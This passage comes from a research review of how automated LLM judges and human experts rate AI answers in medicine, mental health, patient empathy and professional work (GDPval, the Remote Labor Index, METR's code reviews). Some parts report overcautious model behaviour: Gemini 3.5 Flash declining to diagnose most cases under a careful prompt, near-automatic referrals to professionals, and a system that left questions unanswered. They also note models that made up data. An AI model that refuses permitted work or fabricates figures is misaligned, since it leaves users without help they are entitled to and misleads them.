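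Some of the physicians' ratings had problems too. One physician called 87.8% of answers unsafe in another set of 90, chosen to include many on which the two judges disagreed, compared with 5.8% in the set of 120. This physician gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers and never marked one as cut off or unreadable, which the other two did 17 and 19 times. Afrasyab excluded these 90 ratings. The other two physicians agreed with each other on 97.1% of the answers they could judge and sided with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 disputed ones.

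Excluding the reviewer helps the case that GPT-5.4-nano is too strict, because the reviewer called nearly everything unsafe and would have agreed with the model's verdicts on most of those answers. But the copied reasons and overlooked cut-offs would be good grounds for exclusion whatever the reviewer's verdicts. The 6.7% figure comes from the set of 120, so the exclusion doesn't affect it.

Eight unsafe answers are too few to show that a judge misses none. Afrasyab therefore collected 72 more answers, ignoring the judges' labels and selecting for conditions likely to produce unsafe answers, such as missing test results or an instruction to commit. The physicians could judge 66 of them, and a majority rated only six unsafe. The judge flagged all six, but it also flagged about 27 of the 60 safe answers, so only 18% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. With so few unsafe answers, its true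 sensitivity could still be as low as 61%. When one physician's objection was enough to count an answer as unsafe, there were eight unsafe answers, and the judge flagged seven.

The careful prompt also made some models much less helpful. On 330 complete cases with a known diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 lost only 2 percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 75% to 17% because it now declined to diagnose most cases. A score that measured only unsafe overconfidence would have counted all those refusals as safe. These figures come from another automated judge, and no physician checked them.

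### Judges that miss what therapists flag

In mental health, automated judges have made the opposite mistake. For *CounselBench* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues recruited 100 American mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source, which produced 2,000 ratings. They also copied out sentences they considered harmful or dismissive, and sentences with medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

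On average, the experts flagged such medical advice in 7% of their verdicts on GPT-4's answers, 8% on Gemini's, 14% on Llama's and 17% on the human therapists'. Nine automated judges got the same question, and none flagged more than 7% of the answers from any source. The experts also rated toxicity, meaning harmful, stigmatising or dismissive language, on a five-point scale. Their averages ranged from 1.36 for Llama to 2.56 for the therapists, while the automated judges gave every source between 1.00 and 1.05.

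The judges also missed most of the specific sentences that experts had marked as toxic or as medical advice. Their low averages alone could have just meant that they were more lenient overall. At least two experts had marked 111 sentences as toxic, most of them written by the human therapists. Seven of the nine judges found none of these, and the best found three. The best judge for medical advice found 17 of the 61 sentences that at least two experts had marked.

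One of the flagged answers, written by GPT-4 for a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, correctly stated that a class of antidepressants called SSRIs is often the first line of treatment when someone needs medication. Although the answer ended by recommending a mental health professional, a therapist objected: "As a therapist, I try to not suggest medication to my clients." Other experts objected to answers that suggested cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, because they thought a trained person needed to adapt it to the client. For these raters, accurate information can be unsafe if it comes from someone who hasn't assessed the client.

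Therapists disagree about what counts as medical advice. Two or more experts flagged only 61 of the 451 sentences that at least one expert flagged as medical advice. When raters of all experience levels judged the same set of answers, raters with one to three years of experience flagged 19% of them, and raters with five to ten years flagged 2%. Professionals therefore disagree about some of what the judges missed, but the judges also missed most of the sentences that two experts agreed were medical advice.

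Li and colleagues then had ten of the experts write 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, including recommending a medication and speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered them, and five other practitioners checked each answer for the fault its question targeted. This time GPT-4.1, as the judge, flagged far more faults than the experts did. It found medication advice in 97% of GPT-5's answers, compared with the experts' 47%. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, it found medication advice in 53%, where the experts found none, and speculation about symptoms in 83%, compared with the experts' 37%. The judge's rates average three rounds of answers and the experts' rates cover one, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The best of eight judges scored only 0.50 out of 1 on F1, a measure of overlap with the experts' verdicts.

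The difference between the two tasks may explain why the judges erred in opposite directions. In the first, they had to decide for themselves what only a licensed professional should say, and they apparently put very little in that category. In the second, the instructions named the fault, gave one example of it, and asked whether any text in the new answer showed it. A judge could take this to cover any mention of a medicine. The practitioners had the same definition and example, but they seem not to have counted passing mentions as faults.

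A plain agreement rate would hide this difference. On the 120 answers in Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the physicians' majority 62.5% of the time. A judge that called every answer safe would have agreed 93% of the time but missed all eight unsafe answers. For safety, reporting missed dangers and false alarms separately is more informative.

The judges in *CounselBench* are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared four automated judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The automated judges systematically scored answers too high, and their scores were reliable for how informative an answer was but less reliable for its safety.

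### What advice to see a professional is worth

Dietitians and psychologists often like answers that refer people to a professional, but models now do this almost by default. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 35,055 answers by 41 models to questions about mental health treatment. When a patient or caregiver asked, 95% of the answers recommended consulting a professional. Even when a clinician asked, 66% did. Only 11% of all answers included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical recommendations, with rates ranging from under 2% for 21 of the models to 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. If nearly every answer contains a referral, an expert can learn little from its presence and has to judge whether the person asking needed one.

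Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, compared their system MIND, which answers from patient leaflets and similar material, with ChatGPT on 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. One criterion in their automated rubric was appropriate referral, defined as sending the patient to a physician when this is indicated and not doing so when it isn't. MIND scored 4.21 out of 5 on this criterion, and ChatGPT scored 3.61.

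Ten psychiatrists also rated the answers. They decided whether the patient needed to discuss each question with a doctor, and said yes 84.5% of the time, but they didn't grade the referrals themselves. A psychiatrist on the research team noted which answers contained phrases such as "ask your doctor". Neither system's referrals correlated significantly with the psychiatrists' opinion (0.14 for MIND and 0.23 for ChatGPT). This is weak evidence that the systems refer people indiscriminately, because a correlation across 38 questions has to exceed about 0.32 to be significant, and the psychiatrists' answers varied little.

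The safety ratings are more informative because the rubric and the psychiatrists both defined safety as the absence of harmful recommendations. The automated rubric gave MIND 3.84 out of 5 and ChatGPT 3.13, but the psychiatrists rated MIND's answers safe 83.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 83.4%. They also preferred ChatGPT's answers in 57.6% of comparisons. The psychiatrists' coarser three-point scale could have hidden a small difference, but it is unlikely to have hidden one as large as the rubric reported.

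MIND originally received 50 questions and failed to answer 12. Hish and colleagues left those 12 out of the comparison, so the psychiatrists could not mark MIND down for them under the rubric. The researchers consider it appropriate for a conservative system to leave questions about drug interactions to a clinician. But MIND also failed to answer whether escitalopram would change the patient's personality, a common worry that ChatGPT addressed in a few sentences.

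Referral can also raise a total score considerably. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, on health questions from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of them against the physicians' criteria. Agnoli and colleagues sorted the questions by how dangerous a poor answer would be, and found that the overviews did best on the most dangerous ones. They then recalculated the scores for accuracy and completeness without the criteria about seeking care:

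| Risk of the question | With referral criteria | Without referral criteria |
|---|---|---|
| High | 52.4% | 35.9% |
| Medium | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Low | 26.7% | 22.5% |

The high-risk group includes the emergencies, and there the overviews referred people with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. Without the points for these referrals, the high-risk group's score fell below the medium-risk group's.

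Some of the drop has other causes. Agnoli and colleagues identified the criteria by keywords such as "see a doctor" and "call 911", so they probably removed some that also tested medical knowledge, such as which symptoms make a fever an emergency. Another 247 overviews had no criteria left and were excluded from the second calculation. In a real emergency, a referral may be most of what a physician wants from an answer, so an answer can deserve the points it gets for one.

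The high-risk group also contains questions where an oversimplified answer could omit something the person needs to make a decision. On these, the overviews earned only 36.3% of the points for accuracy and completeness, even with the referral criteria included. Where physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 35.4% of the overviews made at least one.

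## How much do tone, clarity and length count, and do lay readers agree?

In a blinded test, senior diabetes specialists in Britain rated a language model's answers above their colleagues' on all six qualities they scored, with the widest gap in empathy. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) built 12 cases, each pairing a real recording from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that tracks sugar levels day and night, with an invented patient history. Six specialists took two cases each and answered 12 questions per case, about topics such as blood sugar swings, food, medication and fear of low readings. They wrote as they would to a patient in routine practice. GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions, using supplied extracts from guidelines and patient leaflets. Three specialists then scored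 each unlabelled answer from 1 to 5, and nobody scored their own.

| Quality | What the raters considered | Model | Specialists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Validation, a nonjudgemental tone, acknowledgement of the emotional burden | 4.37 | 3.30 | 1.06 |
| Actionability | Clear and feasible next steps | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.99 |
| Personalisation | Use of details from the case | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.87 |
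| Clarity | Ease of understanding for a layperson, including structure and wording | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.71 |
| Clinical accuracy | Correct reading of the glucose data | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.56 |
| Guideline adherence | Consistency with established practice | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.50 |

The overall score is the average of the six quality ratings, 4.37 for the model and 3.58 for the specialists. Empathy and clarity account for 38% of that gap, accuracy and guideline adherence for 23%, and the other two qualities for the rest. So the model's advantage lay mostly outside clinical accuracy, although it led there too. These shares show where the answers differed, not how much the specialists cared about each quality. Nobody judged the answers as a whole, so the study can't show whether raters would have preferred a warm answer to a more accurate one.

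The raters also flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each source and a minor one in about 9% to 10%. But 20 of the 23 written comments were on the model's answers. Most of those 20 were about who qualifies for GLP-1 drugs, which the British health service restricts by body mass index.

The comparison favoured the model on tone. The model was instructed to use empathetic, nonjudgemental language, and a diabetes specialist had commented on the tone of its drafts, while the clinicians were told only to use plain English in their usual style. The blinding also largely failed, with raters correctly guessing the source in 81% of ratings. It is unclear how this affected the scores. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, told 1,454 online participants that an answer came from a physician or from a chatbot, sometimes falsely.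 The chatbot label lowered empathy ratings by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. If diabetes specialists share that prejudice, the model's real lead is larger than the table suggests, but specialists who admire the technology would have inflated it.

The specialists agreed more about empathy than about accuracy, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.32 for empathy and 0.09 for accuracy. Much of the agreement on empathy probably comes from the wide gap between the model and the clinicians, since the measure rises when answers differ more. The raters agreed that the model did better, but they hardly agreed on which clinicians' answers were good, with a correlation of only 0.05 for overall quality among those answers.

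### What a good tone consists of

Empathy ratings don't show which features of an answer made it seem empathetic, so Ruben and colleagues asked trained students to score 65 chatbot answers and 65 physicians' answers from a Reddit forum for 13 features, each from 1 (absent) to 3 (very present). The chatbot's answers validated the patient's feelings more (1.81 against 1.19) and used more nonjudgemental language (2.15 against 1.58), but contained just as much jargon. The largest difference was that the physicians, who were anonymous volunteers, sounded more hurried (2.42 against 1.11).

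The online participants, who imagined themselves as the patient, rated the chatbot's answers about one point higher for empathy than the physicians'. Among the physicians' answers, those with warm wording and a clear structure scored highest for empathy. Among the chatbot's, warmth and an unhurried, collaborative manner raised the ratings. The amount of medical information and jargon made no clear difference in either group.

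One pair of answers shows how validation can go too far. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta had read that people who aren't treated as infants live to 35 on average, and was "freaking out". The chatbot called the anxiety understandable, explained the disease, said it was hard to judge how likely the condition was, and suggested seeing a mental health professional for the anxiety. The physician pointed out that the statistic described people who never get treatment, and that the patient seemed to have none of the complications that cause the deaths.

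The chatbot's last suggestion comes close to treating an ordinary reaction as a disorder. Anyone would be frightened by that figure, and correcting the misreading eases the fear more than a referral does. The chatbot's answer is also plain but not specific, and the dietitian who wanted a firm verdict on the cereal would probably object to that. The physician, however, assured a stranger that they would not "drop dead suddenly", based on a forum post and without an examination. A cardiologist could reasonably find that too confident, however kind it was.

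### When detail becomes a fault

Experts can mark an answer down for its length even when all of it is true. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to rate how ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini answered 15 common questions, such as whether to go to the emergency department after a blow to the head. The four-point scale ran from "excellent" (no clarification needed) to "unsatisfactory" (major clarification needed). Clinicians who marked an answer down could tick a reason from a list that included straying off topic, factual errors, too much or too little detail, and unclear language.

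Gerhardinger and colleagues don't report how often the clinicians ticked each reason, so the list shows what could count against an answer but not what usually did. The clinicians also judged the three answers to each question as a set. They agreed that the answers were clear in 79% of ratings, empathetic and professional in 72%, suitably long and detailed in 71%, and complete in 65%. Completeness may have come last because the prompt limited every answer to 150 words. The clinicians' ratings matched one another no better than chance, or barely better (intraclass correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.05), so another panel of eight could easily have put the four qualities in a different order.

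Experts judge clarity by more than short words. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 20 questions in Chinese about the disorder, a rare autoimmune disease that attacks the optic nerves and the spinal cord. By a readability formula, DeepSeek's answers were the easiest, suitable for readers of 13, but three specialists gave Gemini the highest score for readability, 4.08 out of 5 against DeepSeek's 3.87.

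Li and colleagues reread the texts and found that DeepSeek used short sentences and everyday words, whereas Gemini's answers followed a clearer line of argument and used medical terms more precisely. A formula based on sentences and vocabulary does not measure how well an answer is organized. However, the specialists may have been judging what is clear to specialists, and the study did not ask patients which answers they found easier to read.

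Evidence on length is mixed. In the diabetes study, the model's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73, although the clinicians' instructions suggested 150 to 250. Length didn't predict overall quality once Guo and colleagues accounted for whether the model or a clinician wrote the answer. Among the clinicians' answers, each extra 100 words was associated with an empathy score about 0.24 points lower. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, by contrast, longer responses received higher ratings for compassion.

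Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 comparisons of empathy. In one, medical students rated full and brief ChatGPT replies to plastic surgery patients. The full replies scored higher for empathy than the surgical staff's replies, while the brief ones did not differ significantly from the staff's. Extra words may help when they respond to the person and hurt when they only add medical detail, but none of these studies tested this directly.

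### Where experts and the people they serve part ways

A thorough answer takes more effort for a patient to read than for a doctor who already knows the subject. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each reply to 30 patient posts from a Reddit forum, then showed the same answers to five physicians and ten lay raters. On scales from 1 to 5, physicians scored logic, accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and potential harm, while lay raters scored actionability, ease of understanding and trustworthiness. Because the groups scored different qualities, the study can show whether they favoured the same answers, but not whether they would agree about any one quality.

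| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Actionability (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) | Trustworthiness (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.83 |

The physicians saw large differences between the models, but the lay raters trusted all three about equally. The lay raters' ranking of the models for ease of understanding was the reverse of the physicians' ranking for completeness. Among GPT-5's answers, those the physicians rated more complete also tended to be harder for the lay raters to understand (a correlation of −0.38), even though the prompt had asked for a concise reply without unnecessary details.

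Afolabi and colleagues describe physicians and lay raters as generally aligned, which seems generous. Of the 45 correlations between a physicians' score and a lay score, only eight were statistically significant, and two of those were negative. Chance would produce about two significant results. But the study was too small to rule out moderate agreement. Each panel's average scores had an intraclass correlation of about 0.5, so even if the panels' underlying opinions were identical, the correlation between their scores would reach only roughly √(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.5. With 30 posts per model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and half were studying for a first degree, so they may have found medical prose easier than many patients would.

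In the second part of Li and colleagues' study, ten patients in hospital with neuromyelitis optica each put two questions to the three models that had done best with the specialists, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The other columns below come from the specialists' part of the study.

| Model | Characters per answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Humanity | Patient satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
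| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2,126 | 3.85 | 4.12 | 4.50 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 1,535 | 3.78 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,094 | 3.97 | 3.60 | 3.43 | 3.55 |

"Humanity" means attention to the patient's emotional needs, dignity and individual circumstances. Patients were most satisfied with the model that the specialists had rated most humane, and least satisfied with the one the specialists had rated most accurate. Li and colleagues treat this as early evidence that empathy matters to patients. But the three models rank in the same order on completeness and length as they do on humanity, so patients may have been responding to any of these qualities. The models' accuracy scores were within 0.2 points of each other, so patients had little difference in accuracy to react to.

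Cancer patients judged long, considerate answers very differently. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer the messages from 4,257 real written consultations with Chinese oncologists. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then rated the oncologists' and GPT-4's replies for empathy, this time on the same five-point scale. The table gives the share of replies in the top two grades.

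| Subject of the message | Who replied | Oncologists' ratings | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or results | Doctor | 6% | 62% |
| Explaining symptoms or results | GPT-4 | 76% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | Doctor | 30% | 70% |
| Treatment decisions | GPT-4 | 47% | 17% |

Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists gave GPT-4 credit for the comfort, lifestyle tips and reminders it added, while patients struggled to find the important information among them. That fits the replies explaining symptoms, where the patients' preference was slight. For treatment decisions, a simpler explanation may be that GPT-4 often missed the point. Many patients were writing to a doctor who knew their history, which GPT-4 had not seen, and sympathetic phrases probably don't feel caring in a reply that overlooks someone's chemotherapy. The patients considered only 51% of GPT-4's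 replies on treatment at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the doctors'.

Other patients have preferred the chatbot. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* summarises a study by Armbruster and colleagues in which 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. The physicians in that study also found ChatGPT more empathetic. In the review by Howcroft and colleagues, AI scored significantly higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and where both clinicians and patients or lay raters gave scores, the two groups mostly favoured the same side.

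Professionals and lay readers often differed about how much more empathetic the AI answers were, though. In a study of lupus, an autoimmune disease, rheumatologists found ChatGPT significantly more empathetic than their colleagues only in Chinese, while patients found it so only in English. Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with home-made tools, most often a single question, so some of the disagreement may come from people reading the question differently.

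Professionals and lay readers also seem to agree more easily when an improvement benefits everyone. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions that guided them in preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the guided conversations more comprehensive and better matched to the patient's health, and their users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

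### Is tone only polish?

Research on human care gives some reason to think that a kind tone can benefit patients, not just improve ratings, even when the advice is the same. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* links empathic care to greater trust and engagement, and a lack of empathy to avoidance of care and sometimes worse treatment results. But these are associations from relationships between people, and patients may not respond the same way to kind words from a program.

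The closest test with AI is a randomised trial by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. They recruited 915 American adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read a short story unrelated to screening, one read a patient leaflet written by experts, one read a single message from GPT-4.1, and one chatted with GPT-4.1 in the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Participants rated both AI formats as more empathetic than the leaflet. Compared with the story, the AI formats raised the intention to take a stool test by 13 to 14 points out of 100, and the leaflet by 7.5.

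Empathy may explain part of that difference, but the trial can't isolate its effect because the AI messages also took account of the reader's age and gender and appealed to family responsibility and to what other people do. For colonoscopy, a more invasive test, the AI messages did no better than the leaflet despite their higher empathy ratings. Sehgal and colleagues measured intentions right after participants finished reading and don't know how many went on to have a test.

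None of these studies shows that a higher empathy rating for an AI answer leads to better health. The evidence that tone matters to patients' health comes from human care and from intentions, while tone's effect on how people receive an answer is much better established. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), Australians judged the empathy of two AI-written summaries mainly by tone and choice of words, and much less by clinical content. The survey's discussion warns against using such cues to hide inaccuracy. Afolabi and colleagues' lay raters may have been open to such deception, since their trust in an answer had no significant correlation with physicians' ratings of its potential harm for any of the three models.

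## What makes an answer or document usable at work?

Professionals who ask a model for a report, a spreadsheet or a piece of code often need to send it to a client or build it into a product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests how often such work is at least as good as a human expert's. It covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, real estate brokers and industrial engineers. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and, within each, chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer.

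Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the product the practitioner delivered. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which took experts an average of 404 minutes each.

Other practitioners from the same occupation graded the work on those 220 tasks. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choice. A comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

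The grading was only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders may therefore have recognised a machine's work, and could have marked it up or down for that reason.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

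### Why experts rejected the models' work

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written explanations for four models. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Gemini's and Grok's replies often lacked a promised file, didn't use the reference data or were in the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, though all four models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

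Many of these faults create extra work even though they aren't factual errors, so they aren't just matters of taste. If a client asks for a budget as a spreadsheet and gets a paragraph, somebody still has to build the spreadsheet, even if every figure is correct.

The researchers gave each rejected deliverable at most one label, so a slide deck with overlapping text and a wrong total would count under only one heading. The ranking of reasons therefore shows which faults stood out in the graders' explanations better than it shows how often each fault occurred.

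Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest in layout, such as document formatting and slide design, while GPT-5 was strongest in following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. Claude had the better overall result, but that doesn't establish that experts care more about looks than accuracy. Some of GPT-5's formatting errors were serious. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious errors. Claude was also tested through its ordinary user interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature, so part of its lead may come from the software around the model. GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain-text tasks, although those tasks tend to come from different occupations.

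An experiment with GPT-5 came closer to testing how much form matters. A new prompt instructed the model to convert every document to images and check each page for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. The prompt also recommended common fonts, discouraged verbosity and limited the covering message to four sentences. GPT-5 then visually inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate against human experts rose by 5 percentage points.

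Those 5 points don't measure the effect of form alone. The same prompt had GPT-5 match each instruction to the part of the deliverable that addressed it, which would also catch missing content. Patwardhan and colleagues also let the model download material from the web and had it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which a GPT-5 judge picked the best. The judge may have picked a version because its numbers were right. Better formatting could also add more than 5 points, since nearly two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors. To isolate the effect of form, the researchers would have had to give graders the same content in two layouts.

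### Worse than an expert's work, but still usable

A deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 48% of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work although the human's was stronger. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's version was better, which is roughly how often graders disagree. The remaining 29% or so were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% for catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

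How much time a model saves depends heavily on what happens to this middle group. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for a simple routine in which an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, reviewing its draft took 109 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. If the expert redoes the task whenever the draft loses, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. GPT-5 produces a draft 90 times faster than the expert, but the whole process is only 1.12 times faster once reviewing and redoing are included. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the same process takes 464 minutes, so the expert would finish sooner working alone.

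This formula assumes that the expert redoes everything that falls short of a colleague's work. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic deliverables, the share to redo would drop from 61% to about 0.61 × 0.29 = 18%, and the expected time to about 185 minutes. This lower estimate is too optimistic for work where subpar isn't good enough, and neither estimate includes the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. Still, switching the standard from "as good as mine" to "good enough to send" changes the expected time more than switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

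GDPval scores have since risen a great deal. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

It is less clear how well these scores predict whether people use a model at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of the company's most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that the correlation across 19 departments was 0.34. With so few departments, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so this one could be due to chance.

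Newer tests score presentation and content separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks that scores models separately on task success, analysis and presentation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best presentation score of all models but trailed Claude Fable 5 overall. In GDPval, by contrast, Claude led on layout and OpenAI's model led on accuracy. Neither strength seems to belong consistently to one company's models, and a good-looking document remains weak evidence of good analysis.

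### Would a client accept the work?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, set the bar at acceptance by a client. They collected 240 complete projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The freelancers had spent a mean of 28.9 hours on a project, at a mean cost of about $630. AI agents received the same brief and input files. Trained evaluators and subject experts then compared each agent's result with the freelancer's and chose one of three verdicts:

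1. It satisfies the brief less well or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall.

The best agent in October 2025 reached the second or third level on 2.5% of projects. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues had used a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They therefore switched to judging each piece of work as a whole, with a written justification.

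The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Even so, the evaluators would have to be wrong about a huge number of rejections for the correct acceptance rate to be anywhere near the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved on GDPval at about the same time.

Most of the difference probably comes from the kinds of work tested. GDPval's tasks are shorter and lean towards writing, research and administration, which models do well, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or technical drawings. The two tests have similar standards, since both count work that is as good as the human's. But none of the three verdicts clearly fits a result that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but still acceptable to a client. If evaluators gave such results the first verdict,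 the 2.5% understates how much of the work clients would have accepted.

### Code that passes its tests

The gap between correct and usable is especially clear in software, because programmers can check much of the correctness automatically. When a contributor to an open-source project submits a pull request (a proposed change to the code), automated tests check whether the change does what it should. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, decides whether to merge it.

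In *Research Update* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed all the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code. Only one had a fault in its core function.

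METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four ready to merge. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so code that nobody would merge as is could still save most of the work. These estimates are rough, and the staff who made them weren't maintainers of the projects. Both projects are also mature, with hundreds of contributors who depend on documentation and consistent style more than someone writing a script for one afternoon does.

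In METR's follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests from five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores code by automated tests alone.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections must therefore reflect the reviewer's taste or changes in the project's standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5's code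 was substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code, which resembles its trouble with formatting in GDPval.

The real gap could be larger, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the only fault that all four passing pull requests shared in the earlier study. It could also be smaller, because the models got a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises the code after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

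Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for such cases in a small sample of code that had failed the tests, and found one among 27 tasks. In METR's data, at least, far more unusable code passed the tests than usable code failed them.

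Benchmark designers have since tried to build the maintainers' standards into the score. The coding company Cognition had maintainers write the criteria for its benchmark FrontierCode. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part, according to *FrontierCode* (2026), an article by the software vendor Hyrax. In the later version that Artificial Analysis uses, a change scores zero if it fails any check that would block a merge. This is a stricter form of *AI Consilium*'s rule on invented facts.

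### Good advice for somebody else

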